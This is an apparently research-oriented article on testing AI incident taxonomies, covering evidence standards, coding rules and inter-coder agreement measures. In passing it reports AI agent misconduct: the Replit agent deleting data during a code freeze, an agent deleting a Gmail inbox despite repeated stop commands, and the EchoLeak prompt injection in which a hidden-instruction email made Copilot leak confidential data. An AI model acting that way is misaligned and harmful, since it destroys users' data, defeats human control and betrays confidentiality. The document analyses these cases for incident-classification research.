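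Long-running incidents are even harder to classify. A system may go through several versions during the incident, each with different methods and faults, so one list of causes may not describe any version correctly. The system's goal is less likely to change between versions.

Paeth and colleagues don't think any of this is a reason to give up, since aviation and cybersecurity have useful incident reporting despite similar gaps. They recommend recording the uncertainty, as GMF does with its two confidence levels.

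### How much a label explains

Ezell and colleagues object instead that a correct label can still explain very little. Their example is Luda, a South Korean chatbot that made offensive remarks about minorities. AIID had attributed this to "distributional bias". They argue that with more information, an investigator could establish something more precise, such as whether the instructions to human raters had biased the training feedback. That would tell the developer what to change.

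The AI Incident Database's labels for Luda were more detailed than this suggests. Its *Incident 106* lists six known technical failures: adversarial data, distributional bias, unauthorised data, inadequate anonymisation, inappropriate training content, and unsafe exposure or access. But the list partly supports the objection, because some of these failures seem to belong to a different harm. Asia Economy's *'Iruda' Engulfed in Discrimination and Hate Controversy* reports that Luda also revealed users' names and addresses.

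At least two explanations remain for the offensive remarks. The South China Morning Post's *South Korean firm suspends LGBT-hating chatbot over hate speech* reports that Luda learned its language from 10 billion conversations on the messaging service KakaoTalk. Those conversations may well have contained slurs. Users may instead have taught it to talk that way. A headline that the AI Incident Database keeps as a supporting passage describes Luda as "taught hate speech". The developer could fix the first problem by cleaning the training data, and the second by limiting what the chatbot learns from its users. The list marks causes of both kinds as known but doesn't show which produced the remarks.

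Ezell and colleagues propose looking for causes at three levels. System factors are choices made in development, including the training data, the standing instructions to the model, and the scaffolding (the code that connects the model to its users and tools). Contextual factors include an unclear task, excessive access to tools, or a web page with malicious text. Cognitive errors are visible faults in what the agent did with its input, such as overlooking a warning or misreading a request. They stress that the term "cognitive errors" doesn't imply a human-like mind.

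To choose among these, an investigator needs information that news reports almost never contain:

| Information | Examples | What it can help to settle |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Prompts, files and web pages the agent read, its written reasoning, its actions | Whether the input was misleading, and what the agent did with it |
| System documentation and access | Model version, settings, record of recent changes, a chance to rerun the system | Whether training or an update made the failure likely |
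| Tool information | Permissions, versions, error messages, state before and after use | Whether the agent had too much access, or a tool failed |

For the Replit deletion, logs could show whether the instruction to change nothing was still in the model's input when the agent deleted the data. Platform documentation could show whether anything besides that instruction enforced the freeze. Even logs may not show why the agent acted, because a model's written reasoning doesn't always match the process that led to its actions. The logs may also no longer exist if a tester starts a year after the incident. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

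The team's own case study shows that public information may reveal only part of a failure's cause. EchoLeak was a vulnerability that researchers found in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, and reported to Microsoft. A malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data. From public accounts, Ezell and colleagues could tell that the scaffolding had failed to stop the email or the leak. They could not tell whether the model had failed to separate the hidden commands from the user's requests, or had separated them and followed the hidden commands anyway.

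This objection weakens GMF as a guide to repairs more than it weakens the test of a catalogue. The test only needs to show whether the catalogue has a suitable row. If it has a single row for "biased training data or feedback", data full of slurs and badly instructed raters both belong there, and the coder needn't decide between them. If it has a row for each, the coder can't choose between them from the public reports on Luda. The tester can merge such rows before coding starts or accept that many incidents will be coded as "not enough information". Merging makes the row broader, though, so a fit is weaker evidence for the catalogue.

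### Rules to fix before coding

Before coding starts, the tester has to decide whether an incident gets one category or several. Allowing only one makes the percentages add up to 100 and the coders' choices easier to compare, but it discards information when several things went wrong. A reasonable compromise is to have coders name one main category and any number of others. The tester can then calculate coverage both from the main category alone and from all the categories named.

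Choosing a main category requires a rule about chains of causes. Suppose an agent reads a web page with hidden instructions and sends a user's private data to a stranger. The page was malicious, the scaffolding didn't filter it, and the agent obeyed it. Ezell and colleagues advise using whichever category best helps to identify a fix, and accept that some factors belong in more than one. That works for an investigator, but two coders could follow the advice and choose differently. A stricter rule is to choose the proximate failure, meaning the last point before the harm at which the system did something it shouldn't have or failed to do something it should have. Everything earlier that made the harm possible is a contributing cause. In this example, the proximate failure is that the agent sent the data. A catalogue of causes may have no row for that, because its rows describe earlier points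 in the chain. In that case, the tester should ask for the nearest earlier cause of the type the catalogue lists.

Testers also have to decide in advance what evidence each confidence level requires. GMF leaves this to the coder's judgement, but a tester can base it on the type of source. "Known" could require an official investigation, a court finding, published logs or the developer's own account of the failure. Anonymous sources and outside experts would then support "potential" at most. Coders should treat a developer's account with some caution, since a company may prefer to blame a user or a supplier. They should also record the passage that supports each label so that others can check it.

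The age of the incident also affects the evidence. The NTSB documents on the Uber crash came out about twenty months after the crash. A test limited to incidents at least two years old would have better evidence but would leave no incidents for a list as new as OWASP's. A tester who needs recent incidents can record the date of the last report read and expect more "potential" labels.

Finally, coders need separate codes for "not enough information" and "no category fits". If the two share a code, every badly reported incident looks like a gap in the catalogue. Coders can tell them apart by writing down the cause in one plain sentence before opening the catalogue. If they can't write that sentence, they should not assign a category. Writing the cause first also keeps the catalogue from influencing their answer.

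| What the coder can establish | Code |
|---|---|
| A cause, from a source that meets the standard, and a row that describes it | The category, marked known |
| A probable cause, and a row that describes it | The category, marked potential |
| A known or probable cause, but no row that describes it | No category fits, marked known or potential |
| A failure, but no cause more likely than others | Not enough information |
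| No failure of the kind the catalogue lists | Out of scope |

A record may contain enough information to classify an incident in one catalogue but not in another. Reports on the Replit deletion, for example, establish the failure mode but not the cause. The tester should therefore apply "not enough information" to the property the catalogue classifies, such as the cause, and not to the incident as a whole.

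### One crash under four taxonomies

The Uber crash is a good case for comparing taxonomies because its reports are unusually detailed. *Blind Spot*, an account published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the last seconds before the collision. The car's laser sensor identified Herzberg as a moving bicycle on a collision course, and the software dropped its earlier plan, which had not accounted for the bicycle's motion. Uber's developers had disabled the emergency braking and steering because they behaved erratically, so the car began to slow only gradually. It was travelling at 40 miles per hour with 1.2 seconds left, and the system alerted the safety driver one second later.

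AIID lists this crash as classified under GMF, the MIT taxonomy and two versions of the CSET taxonomy. The MIT labels below are the machine-assigned ones from AIID, and Raji and colleagues chose their category themselves. The GMF and CSET entries are labels a coder could reasonably assign from the definitions.

| Taxonomy | What it sorts | Labels for the crash |
|---|---|---|
| GMF | Goal, method and technical cause | Autonomous driving (known); visual object detection (known); generalisation failure (potential) |
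| Raji and colleagues | Ways in which a product doesn't work | Missing safety features |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Entity, intent and timing | AI; unintentional; post-deployment |
| CSET harm taxonomy | Type of harm, and whether it occurred | Tangible harm that occurred (a death) |

The GMF cause is the least certain entry. A generalisation failure means that a model performs badly in situations unlike those in its training data. This fits if the data included too few people crossing away from a crosswalk. But if the engineers made no provision for such people, the fault lies in the design. "Generalisation failure" would then fit poorly, and none of GMF's most common causes describes a design fault well. Disabling the brakes was another engineering decision, and the driver's distraction isn't a technical cause.

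Raji and colleagues classify the crash under missing safety features. They cite the NTSB's criticism that the companies involved in this crash and in a fatal Tesla crash lacked adequate safeguards, such as remote monitoring of the people supervising the cars. They describe the lack of safeguards as a more serious hazard than the car's inability to detect a pedestrian. Another coder could choose "design failures" from the same taxonomy because of how the software handled jaywalkers, and would be correct about a different part of the causal chain. If coders must choose the proximate failure, the crash belongs under missing safety features, because the lack of hard braking came after the software had misjudged the scene.

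The MIT labels depend on who the reports present as the main cause. A coder using the police reports might choose "human" because of the driver, and one using the NTSB documents might choose "human" because of Uber's engineers. The timing is also debatable. The car was on a public road, which suggests "post-deployment", but it was a test vehicle, and Uber had disabled its automatic emergency braking before the drive. Only "unintentional" is fairly secure, since nobody has suggested that anyone meant to kill Herzberg.

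The CSET label is the easiest of the four to assign because it doesn't require a judgment about the cause. CSET defines tangible harm as observable injury, loss or damage, and the first reports included the death. A coder in March 2018 could have assigned that label with confidence, while the right code under GMF and Raji's taxonomy was still "not enough information".

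## Measuring agreement between human and machine coders

Two careful coders could easily choose different causes for the Uber crash, though both would record a death. To measure how often coders differ across a sample, a tester has at least two of them classify the same incidents independently and then compares their labels. If the labels often differ, another team could get a very different coverage figure from the same catalogue and incidents.

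### Exact match and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure is exact match, or raw agreement. It is the share of incidents to which both coders gave the same label:

*p*<sub>o</sub> = incidents with the same label / all incidents coded

Exact match ignores luck. Two coders who assigned labels at random would still agree on some incidents, and on more of them if the catalogue had few categories or if one category took most of the incidents. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It uses the expected agreement *p*<sub>e</sub>, which is how often the coders would match if each used every category as often as they actually did but assigned it at random:

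*p*<sub>e</sub> = Σ *a*<sub>k</sub> *b*<sub>k</sub>

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *a*<sub>k</sub> is the share of incidents that the first coder put in category *k*, and *b*<sub>k</sub> is the second coder's share. Kappa is 1 if the coders always agree, 0 if they agree as often as they would by chance, and negative if they agree less often than that.

The same exact match can give very different kappas:

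| Categories and how both coders use them | Exact match | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven, used equally | 80% | 14% | 0.77 |
| Two, split 70 to 30 | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Two, split 90 to 10 | 80% | 82% | −0.11 |

The 90-to-10 split is the main concern when testing a catalogue, because decisions about whether an incident fits any category are often that lopsided. Suppose two coders each mark 10 of 100 incidents "no category fits", but never the same ones. Their exact match on this question is still 80%, because they agree on the 80 incidents that neither marked, even though there is no incident that both think falls outside the catalogue.

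*The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, classified AI incidents by whether and how someone stopped the system. Its two coders agreed on 91% of incidents in a preliminary screen (kappa 0.47), 80% for the mechanism that stopped the system (0.46) and 60% for feasibility (0.32). These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement of about 83%, 63% and 41%. Because most incidents fell into one category, "no stop", the study recommends reading kappa together with raw agreement. A low kappa on such a sample may mean that the coders are bad at recognising the rare cases, or that there were too few rare cases to judge.

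For residue, a second figure that leaves out the incidents neither coder marked as residue is useful, because those agreements are easy. The tester doubles the number of incidents both coders marked as residue and divides by the two coders' total number of residue marks. If each coder marks ten incidents and six are the same, the result is 12 out of 20, or 60%, even though the exact match is 92%.

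Kappa should also be reported with a margin of error. A rough standard error is √(*p*<sub>o</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>o</sub>)/*n*) / (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>), where *n* is the number of incidents. With 100 incidents and a 70-to-30 split, the kappa of 0.52 has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.19. Halving that margin requires 400 incidents.

### Scales and multiple labels

Some taxonomies place incidents on a scale, such as severity from low to high. Exact match and Cohen's kappa treat a near miss on the scale the same as a large one. Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) penalises each disagreement by the square of its distance, so a gap of three levels costs nine times as much as a gap of one:

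κ<sub>w</sub> = 1 − Σ (*i* − *j*)² *O*<sub>ij</sub> / Σ (*i* − *j*)² *E*<sub>ij</sub>

*O*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of incidents that the first coder rated *i* and the second rated *j*. The share expected by chance is *E*<sub>ij</sub> = *a*<sub>i</sub> *b*<sub>j</sub>.

Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For example, two coders rate ten incidents on a four-level scale and agree on eight. Each coder uses levels 1 and 4 three times each and levels 2 and 3 twice each. If they confused levels 2 and 3 on the other two incidents, once in each direction, QWK is 0.93. If they confused levels 1 and 4 instead, it is 0.38. Exact match is 80% and Cohen's kappa is 0.73 in both cases. The rows of a failure catalogue rarely have a natural order, so QWK is mainly useful for ratings such as severity.

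If coders can give an incident several labels, as in GMF, they will often agree on some and differ on others. The Jaccard index divides the number of labels that both coders gave by the number that at least one of them gave:

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

If one coder chooses distributional bias, limited dataset and adversarial data, and another chooses distributional bias, limited dataset and lack of transparency, they share two of the four labels chosen between them, and the index is 0.5. The tester then averages the index over all incidents. The index does not correct for chance agreement. Two coders who each picked four labels at random from a list of eight would average about 0.36.

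### The MIT pilot

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify incidents from AIID, 1,600 of them according to its *How is AI harming us?* page. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original design, which sent two requests per incident to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. In the first, the model summarised the reports, listed the harms and assigned the MIT labels. In the second, it rated the severity of each harm from the structured list of harms alone, because commentary in the reports had led to misclassifications. Spot-checks suggested that the severity ratings for around 20% of incidents differed from a human's by one or two points.

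The MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) reports a more careful but very small comparison. The team chose ten incidents, one from each of the seven MIT domains and a second from each of the three most common. Two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the raw reports separately and classified each incident under five taxonomies. They followed the same instructions as the models and were not to use outside knowledge. They then discussed their differences and settled on consensus labels.

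The team then compared eight models with the consensus. One was Sonnet 4, which the tracker used at the time. The seven possible replacements were three other Claude models (Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5), Google's Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview, OpenAI's GPT 5.2, and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5.

| Taxonomy | Ratings compared | Agreement between the two reviewers | Models against the consensus, compared with the reviewers' agreement |
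|---|---|---|---|
| Harm severity, for ten types of harm | 100 | QWK 0.31 | Several higher, with Haiku 4.5, Gemma 3 27B and Kimi K2.5 furthest ahead |
| Risk level under the EU AI Act, four levels | 10 | QWK 0.56 | Much lower, with four of the eight models below zero |
| MIT causal taxonomy (entity, intent, timing) | 30 | Exact match, as the categories have no order | All eight clearly higher |
| MIT domain, seven categories | 10 | Exact match | Most about the same, with Gemini 3 Flash Preview clearly higher |
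| MIT subdomain, 24 categories | 10 | Exact match | Some lower, by about one incident |

On a common scale for interpreting kappa, 0.31 is "fair" and 0.56 is "moderate". The team attributes the reviewers' disagreements to differences in experience, incomplete reports and taxonomies that require judgement. The severity figure may also be low for the same reason as in *The Law of Stop*. Most incidents presumably involve only a few of the ten types of harm, so most of the 100 ratings would be at the bottom of the severity scale.

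Because the models did badly on the EU risk levels, the team revised the instructions for that taxonomy. They had Opus 4.6 read the models' explanations, especially where a model had disagreed with the consensus, and propose five clarifications. They tested each separately, then all five together. With all five, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the reviewers' agreement on every taxonomy.

That is an encouraging result but weak evidence, because the team measured the improvement on the same ten incidents that had prompted the clarifications. Trying several versions and keeping the best also inflates the score. A model that matches the consensus on 60% of incidents in the long run has a 17% chance of matching on at least eight of any ten. With six independent attempts, the chance that at least one does that well is about 67%. Six sets of instructions tried on the same incidents aren't independent,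 so the real effect is smaller, but it still inflates the score. The team acknowledges the problem and plans to confirm the results on human-reviewed incidents it did not use for the revision.

A sample of ten incidents also leaves a wide margin of error. If two coders agree on eight of ten, their true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If they agreed on 80 of 100, the range would be 71% to 87%. The team therefore treats differences of one or two incidents as noise.

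According to the MIT AI Incident Tracker, its tool agrees with expert consensus about as well as two independent experts agree with each other. This standard is easier to meet than matching the consensus as often as a single expert does. If two reviewers each match the consensus on 80% of incidents and make their mistakes independently, they will match each other on only 64% to 68%. A model that matches the consensus on 70% would then beat the human baseline while being worse than either reviewer. A fairer baseline would be how often a third expert, who had no part in the consensus, agrees with it, measured in the same way as for the models.

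The pilot also couldn't test how well coders recognise residue, because the team sampled the incidents by MIT domain and required the models to choose one category in each taxonomy.

### Other tests of language models

In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, Lambros and Wilson (2026) used models on a much larger scale. They had Qwen 235B, Llama 405B and DeepSeek V3 assign 6,639 incidents to one of 20 candidate entries for the OWASP list or to "out of scope". Both lead the OWASP project that produces the list, which covers security risks in software built on language models. Most of the incidents came from public databases of software vulnerabilities, and 342 came from AIAAIC.

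One human reviewer then checked 1,200 incidents. For each, the reviewer chose a label from the text alone, looked at the models' votes, and made a final decision. The reviewer's first label differed from the models' consensus 75% of the time, and after seeing the votes, the reviewer still overrode the consensus on 553 incidents (46%). The 1,200 included incidents on which the models disagreed among themselves, so these rates may not hold for the whole collection. Lambros and Wilson acknowledge that a single reviewer's labels are an uncertain standard, and their analysis has not been peer reviewed.

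The models' accuracy varied widely between categories. When they labelled an incident "prompt injection" (an attack that slips instructions into a model's input), they were right about 93% of the time. When they labelled one "vector and embedding weaknesses" (a narrow class of attacks on the numerical representations that some systems search), they were right 13% of the time. An overall accuracy figure would hide this difference, so a tester who uses a language model should report its accuracy for each category.

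Two other studies of AI incidents compared a single model with human coders. *What Comes After Harm?* (2025) classified what companies and others did to repair harm in 1,060 AIAAIC incidents. In a sample of 200 incidents, with 20 for each type of action, three coders agreed 93% of the time on the type of action and 90% on who was involved. GPT-4 Turbo was 87% accurate on the type of action and 79% on who was involved.

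These percentages may overstate the agreement. The model had to decide for each type of action whether it was present. If the scores count each decision separately, and a typical incident has one of ten types, a program that always answered "absent" would be right 90% of the time, which is better than GPT-4 Turbo's score. Two coders who each picked one type at random would agree on 82% of the decisions, and raw agreement of 93% would then correspond to a kappa of about 0.61.

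Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues (2024), in *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready*, tested ChatGPT on a taxonomy for AI security incidents. Its agreement with the human coders was about 0.55, compared with 0.71 among the humans. Bieringer and colleagues concluded that language models should only support human coders in this task. The MIT team was more optimistic, but it used different models, different taxonomies and a different measure of agreement, so the two results don't contradict each other. A tester using another catalogue can't rely on either result and has to compare the model with human coders on that catalogue.

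### Tests with human coders

The largest of the human tests is in *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which classified 1,331 incidents involving children. Two members of the team independently coded a random sample of 150. Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that also works with missing labels and more than two coders, was 0.73 for types of harm and 0.67 for failure modes. Cohen's kappa was 0.58 for a yes-or-no flag on whether the worst case was plausible.

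Jiao and colleagues follow the convention that an alpha above 0.80 supports firm conclusions and one between 0.67 and 0.80 supports only tentative ones, so they call all their findings on failure modes provisional. On the scale the MIT team used, 0.67 would count as "substantial" agreement. The number itself and what the coders disagreed about are more informative than the adjective. Agreement was lower on failure modes than on harms, as one would expect, because public reports contain little information about causes.

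Bieringer and colleagues tested a taxonomy made up of questions about details such as the attack, the target and the resulting harm. Two team members first tried it on 16 incidents and revised the questions. Three members then coded five incidents with the new version, and their agreement, measured by the Jaccard index, ranged from 0.65 to 0.78. This shows that people who know the taxonomy well can apply it in similar ways. It's less clear how consistently other people would apply it, because the coders had helped to write it.

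*Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) sorts failures of deployed AI systems into six classes. Bajaj labelled the incidents, and an engineer at Meta independently labelled a sample of 20. They agreed on all 20, so kappa was 1.00; chance would have produced agreement of about 21%. Luck is unlikely to explain this result, because if the true rate of agreement were 86%, they would match on all 20 only about 5% of the time. Even an 86% rate would mean a kappa of about 0.82.

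However, the design makes the score easier to achieve. The engineer worked from descriptions of the incidents, and whoever wrote a description may already have decided what went wrong. Bajaj also chose the sample to cover all five classes that had real incidents, so every incident already had a category, as in the MIT pilot. Bajaj discloses that the engineer wrote a closely related paper, which Bajaj cites. Someone who works on the same questions may share assumptions that an outside coder would not.

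Two of the four ambiguous cases in the sample involved invented legal advice or citations. They could be classified by mechanism, as model failures, or by consequence, as safety and compliance failures. Both coders classified them by consequence. Their agreement could mean that the definitions are clear, or that two people with similar backgrounds interpreted an unclear definition in the same way.

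Bajaj also wrote a program that assigns classes by keyword. It matched the original labels on 49 of 50 incidents, 14 of which were composites rather than real events. Because Bajaj developed the keywords on those same 50 incidents, the paper presents the result only as a consistency check.

CSET, whose harm taxonomy the AI Incident Database (AIID) hosts, has the most transparent arrangement. According to AIID's *CSETv1_Annotator-1* page, two annotators classify every incident independently, colleagues review the annotations, and a random selection goes through quality control before publication. The database has separate entries for individual annotators, including a *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page. Neither page gives an agreement statistic, but a tester can calculate one from the separate labels. The result might be too high, because the review before publication may have removed some disagreements.

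CSET's form would make that calculation useful because it asks separately whether an AI system was involved, whether harm occurred, and whether the technology can be clearly linked to the harm. A tester could see which of these questions annotators disagree on. Many questions allow "maybe", so the tester would have to report how often both annotators chose it. Other fields, such as the AI methods used, accept free text, and someone would have to standardise those answers before comparing them.

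| Test | Incidents | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 10, chosen by domain | Two AI researchers | QWK 0.31 for severity, 0.56 for EU risk level |
| Jiao and colleagues | 150, chosen at random | Two team members | Alpha 0.73 for harms, 0.67 for failure modes |
| Bieringer and colleagues | 5, from existing databases | Three authors of the taxonomy | Mean Jaccard 0.71 |
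| Bajaj | 20, chosen to cover five classes | The author and one engineer | Kappa 1.00 |

The measures differ, so nobody can rank the taxonomies by these numbers. The figures from Jiao and colleagues are probably the most useful guide to what someone testing a failure catalogue can expect. They come from a fairly large random sample of the same three databases a tester would use, and one of the figures concerns failure modes.

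### Agreement after discussion

Teams usually settle their disagreements by discussion, which often improves the labels, for example when one coder has missed a paragraph in a report. But agreement measured after discussion is meaningless, because the final labels match by design. Jiao and colleagues were right to calculate their figures before any discussion.

Coders working independently can agree much less than a study's later figures suggest. *How K-12 Educators Use AI* (2025) covers conversations between teachers and an AI system rather than incidents, but the coding task is similar. Two trained coders working independently reached a kappa of 0.59 on the teachers' requests and 0.30 on the AI's responses. The study also reports later figures of 0.81 and 0.83, which on their own would make the categories look much easier to apply than they were for two people working alone.

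Discussion can also spread a mistake. If one coder is more senior or more confident, the other may give way, and the final label doesn't show which of them was right. The same can happen when a person checks a model's answer. In the analysis by Lambros and Wilson, the reviewer disagreed with the models on about 900 incidents before seeing their votes and on 553 afterwards. Seeing the votes therefore led the reviewer to adopt the models' answer on roughly 350 incidents. Some of those changes were surely corrections, but the reviewer may have made others because the models' answer looked reasonable once it was visible.

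A tester should therefore save each coder's original labels before anyone compares them, and publish them with the final ones, ideally with a short note on why each label changed. If most changes corrected a misreading, readers can trust the final labels more than the original agreement suggests. If most changes came from the coders deciding how to interpret a category, another team could decide differently.

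### Where disagreements come from

A low kappa may result from problems with the report, the coder or the boundary between two categories. Each problem needs a different remedy, and the tester can't identify which one is present from kappa alone.

Some reports are too thin or contradictory to support one answer. Mylius traced some of the widest gaps between his tool and human raters to sparse or inconsistent reports. A tester can check whether disagreements cluster in incidents with few reports, or in those that one coder marked "not enough information". More training won't help with these disagreements. It is best to calculate agreement in two stages, first on whether an incident can be classified at all, then on the category for incidents that both coders classified.

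Other disagreements come from the coders. Bieringer and colleagues found the largest differences in the fields about harm, where two of the three coders had much less background than the third. Written guidance and practice on incidents outside the sample can reduce such differences. To see how much of the disagreement is inconsistency, the tester can have a coder recode some incidents a few weeks later.

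This check is easy with a language model. The MIT AI Incident Tracker team ran each model three times on every incident. Opus 4.6 gave consistent ratings 94% of the time on average across the five taxonomies, compared with 69% for Haiku 4.5. Haiku 4.5 was nevertheless among the models furthest above the human baseline on harm severity. A good score from a single run may be partly luck, so a tester should run the model several times and report the variation.

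The third source is the catalogue itself. In the study by Jiao and colleagues, agreement was lowest where coders had to distinguish a violation of contextual norms from a failure to comply with governance rules, or improper use from malicious use. Contextual norm violation was also their most common failure mode, with 398 incidents. Better coders could not choose reliably between categories that all apply to the same incident. In Lambros and Wilson's example, a deepfake video that spreads political falsehoods is misinformation, a use of AI as a weapon, and possibly a way around a content filter.

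A table showing which categories the coders confused with each other will usually reveal these overlaps. If most disagreements involve two neighbouring categories, the tester can define the boundary more clearly or merge them. After either change, the tester needs new incidents for the next measurement, for the same reason that the MIT team needs them to check its revised instructions.

Rules for choosing between several valid labels can also be unclear. In one of Jiao and colleagues' examples, a weapons detector at a school near Baltimore mistook a student's bag of chips for a gun, and armed police handcuffed the student. The team coded the system's poor reliability as the most proximal failure and noted the lack of human confirmation before an armed response as a contributing failure. But the missing confirmation came later, so a coder who takes "proximal" to mean the last failure before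 the harm would reverse the two.

Even small slips in wording can make coders disagree. One CSET question is whether "developers, producers or researchers" tested the system, but the definition below it refers to "developers, producers or journalists". If a journalist tested the system, a coder who follows the question will answer differently from one who follows the definition, though neither has made a mistake. Coding a few practice incidents reveals many such slips before they can affect the result.

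### Agreement on a wrong label

Two coders can agree and both be wrong. In March 2018, two people reading the police chief's first statement on the Uber crash could both have concluded that no system had failed, and this would have counted as agreement in calculating kappa. Coders who read the same reports, follow the same guidance and have similar training are likely to make some of the same mistakes, which agreement statistics can't detect.

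Language models may be especially likely to make the same mistakes as each other because developers train them on much of the same text. Agreement among three models is therefore weaker evidence that a category is correct than agreement among three people with different backgrounds. Agreement among repeated runs of one model is weaker still. A self-consistency of 94% means that Opus 4.6 usually gave the same answer again, whether or not it was correct.

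The shared error that matters most for a catalogue test is the forced fit. If both coders always find some category for an incident, they can reach a high kappa and report no residue. Lambros and Wilson found a similar problem. The classifier behind their ranking never used "out of scope", although the reviewer placed about 38% of the 1,200 checked incidents there. A model they tested later recognised about half of them. (The paper is inconsistent here, since it also reports that the models' consensus placed 2,394 incidents out of scope.) Many of the out-of-scope incidents involved no language model, so they would not count as residue. But a coder that assigns a biased hiring tool to a list of language-model vulnerabilities would probably miss real residue too. The models all date from 2024 or 2025. Newer ones may do better, but a tester should check this before relying on them.

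One way to check whether coders force incidents into categories is to include some that clearly fit none, without telling the coders which ones they are. If a person or model assigns a category to most of these, a low share of unclassified incidents from that coder is little evidence that the catalogue is complete. It also helps to choose coders who had no part in writing the catalogue, and to use models from different developers. Most teams review only the incidents on which their coders disagreed, so they miss errors the coders share. The tester should also draw a random sample from the incidents on which the coders agreed, and have someone who hasn't seen the labels reread those reports.

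## Handling the incidents that fit no category

Some incidents will still have no clear category after the coders have settled their labels. The incident may be outside the catalogue's scope, the reports may contain too little information, two categories may fit equally well, or the catalogue may have no category for the failure. Only incidents left unclassified for this last reason count as residue.

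Separating the reasons an incident has no single clear category can greatly change a catalogue's measured coverage. Suppose a tester codes 100 incidents. One category clearly fits 52 of them, and two categories fit another 8. Of the rest, 20 are out of scope, 15 have too little information to classify, and 5 involve a failure that the catalogue doesn't list. The catalogue then covers 60 of the 65 incidents that can test it, or 92%. A tester who counted every incident without a single clear category as a gap would report 52%.

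### A decision procedure

Coders can separate the four reasons by working through the same questions in the same order:

1. Is the incident in scope, under the rule fixed before coding? If not, code it "out of scope" and note which part of the rule excludes it.
2. Can you state the cause or failure mode, whichever the catalogue sorts, in one sentence? If not, code it "not enough information".
3. Does your sentence meet the definition of at least one row, as written? If one row fits, assign it. If several fit, assign them all, pick a main one by the agreed rule, and mark the overlap.
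4. If no row fits, code it "no category fits". Name the nearest row and say which part of its definition the incident fails to meet.

An incident is residue if both coders independently reach the fourth step. If only one does, the incident is disputed, and the tester should list it separately.

Two of the examples below come from *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which presents a taxonomy of failures between people and AI agents, built from 695 incidents in AIID and AIAAIC.

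| Incident | Catalogue | Difficulty | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a pedestrian | OWASP's list for AI agents | The list covers software agents | Out of scope |
| A phone's AI summary announces a darts result before the final | GMF's technical causes | The summary was false, but a news report may not show why | Not enough information |
| A lawyer cites court cases that a chatbot invented | The taxonomy by Li and colleagues | "Hallucination" and "improper use" both fit | Both, with the overlap marked |
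| An agent keeps deleting a Gmail inbox after repeated commands to stop | Microsoft's 2019 list | No attacker, and no row for ignoring a stop command | No category fits |

The last example does not fit "side effects", even though the agent damaged its surroundings. That row describes damage done in pursuit of a goal, and the user had already told the agent to stop pursuing its goal.

Scope decisions need as much care as category decisions because they can remove a large part of the sample. Wang and colleagues screened 950 candidate records and excluded 255: 135 involved no real agent, 52 involved no actual failure or harm, and 68 involved harm that arose outside the interaction between the agent and the people around it, such as a dispute over training data. Two team members independently screened 50 candidates and reached a kappa of 0.85. The team published the count for each criterion,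 which shows readers what the test left out.

Some scope rules need an exception. *Compound AI System Reliability* (2026), which covers 150 failures in systems built from several AI components, excludes cloud outages and other external causes unless the system's own design made the outage worse. Without that exception, the study would omit cases in which a short outage exposed a design fault.

Missing information often affects one question about an incident but not others. In the Agent Incident Registry, the sources for 390 of the 487 records don't show whether a safeguard held. A catalogue of safeguard failures could therefore be used to classify at most 97 records, but Kumar and colleagues, who built the registry, could still label other features of the remaining 390.

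When Li and colleagues weren't sure whether an incident had caused harm, they assumed the worst. In one incident, a chatbot persuaded a user to have her dog put down. They couldn't tell whether that was the wrong decision, so they coded the incident as if it was. This is a reasonable way to record possible harm but would be a bad way to assign causes, because the coder would be treating missing information as evidence for the most alarming explanation.

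Missing information can also look like a conflict between categories. In Bajaj's taxonomy, a wrong answer from a model belongs in "safety and compliance" if it is an unchecked legal citation, in "integration" if it came from an out-of-date document index, and in "model drift" if a supplier had changed the model. A coder who hesitates among these may not know the cause. If another fact about the incident would settle the choice, the code is "not enough information". If the coder knows everything relevant and two categories still fit, the categories overlap. The catalogue covers the incident either way, so an overlap is a reason to improve the definitions, not a sign of a gap.

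Testers can show how much disputed incidents affect coverage by calculating it twice, first counting all of those incidents as residue and then none of them. Kumar and colleagues did something similar with the registry. They flagged 113 records in which it was debatable whether the agent itself had acted. As coded, 33% of the records in which an agent acted involved actual harm. When they reassigned the debatable records to make that share as low and then as high as possible, it ranged from 27% to 42%.

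### Generative AI and the engineering list

Li and colleagues' study of 499 generative-AI incidents is the best-documented case of applying a catalogue to incidents it was not written for. They started from Raji and colleagues' taxonomy of ways AI products fail to work, and used the MIT causal taxonomy to think of further possibilities. Two of the team practised on a random 10% of the incidents, coded the rest independently, and met periodically to settle every disagreement, but the team reports no agreement statistic.

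They changed the starting list in two ways. They made its categories more specific, for instance by dividing implementation failures into hallucination, failure of commonsense reasoning, and failure to comply with contextual norms. They also found many incidents in which the problem lay in how somebody used the system. The original list concerned engineering, so they added new modes for these. The final version has 14 modes in four groups:

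| Group | Occurrences | Failure modes |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 112 | Problematic data collection and use (86), poor-quality training data (25), resource demands (3) |
| Development and evaluation | 118 | Hallucination (56), failure to comply with contextual norms (36), lack of robustness against adversarial prompting (19), failure of safety guardrails (13), failure of commonsense reasoning (2) |
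| Release | 9 | Unanticipated use (6), lack of transparency about capabilities or limitations (3) |
| Use | 301 | Malicious use (198), undisclosed or unwelcome use (80), improper use (23), contested use (7) |

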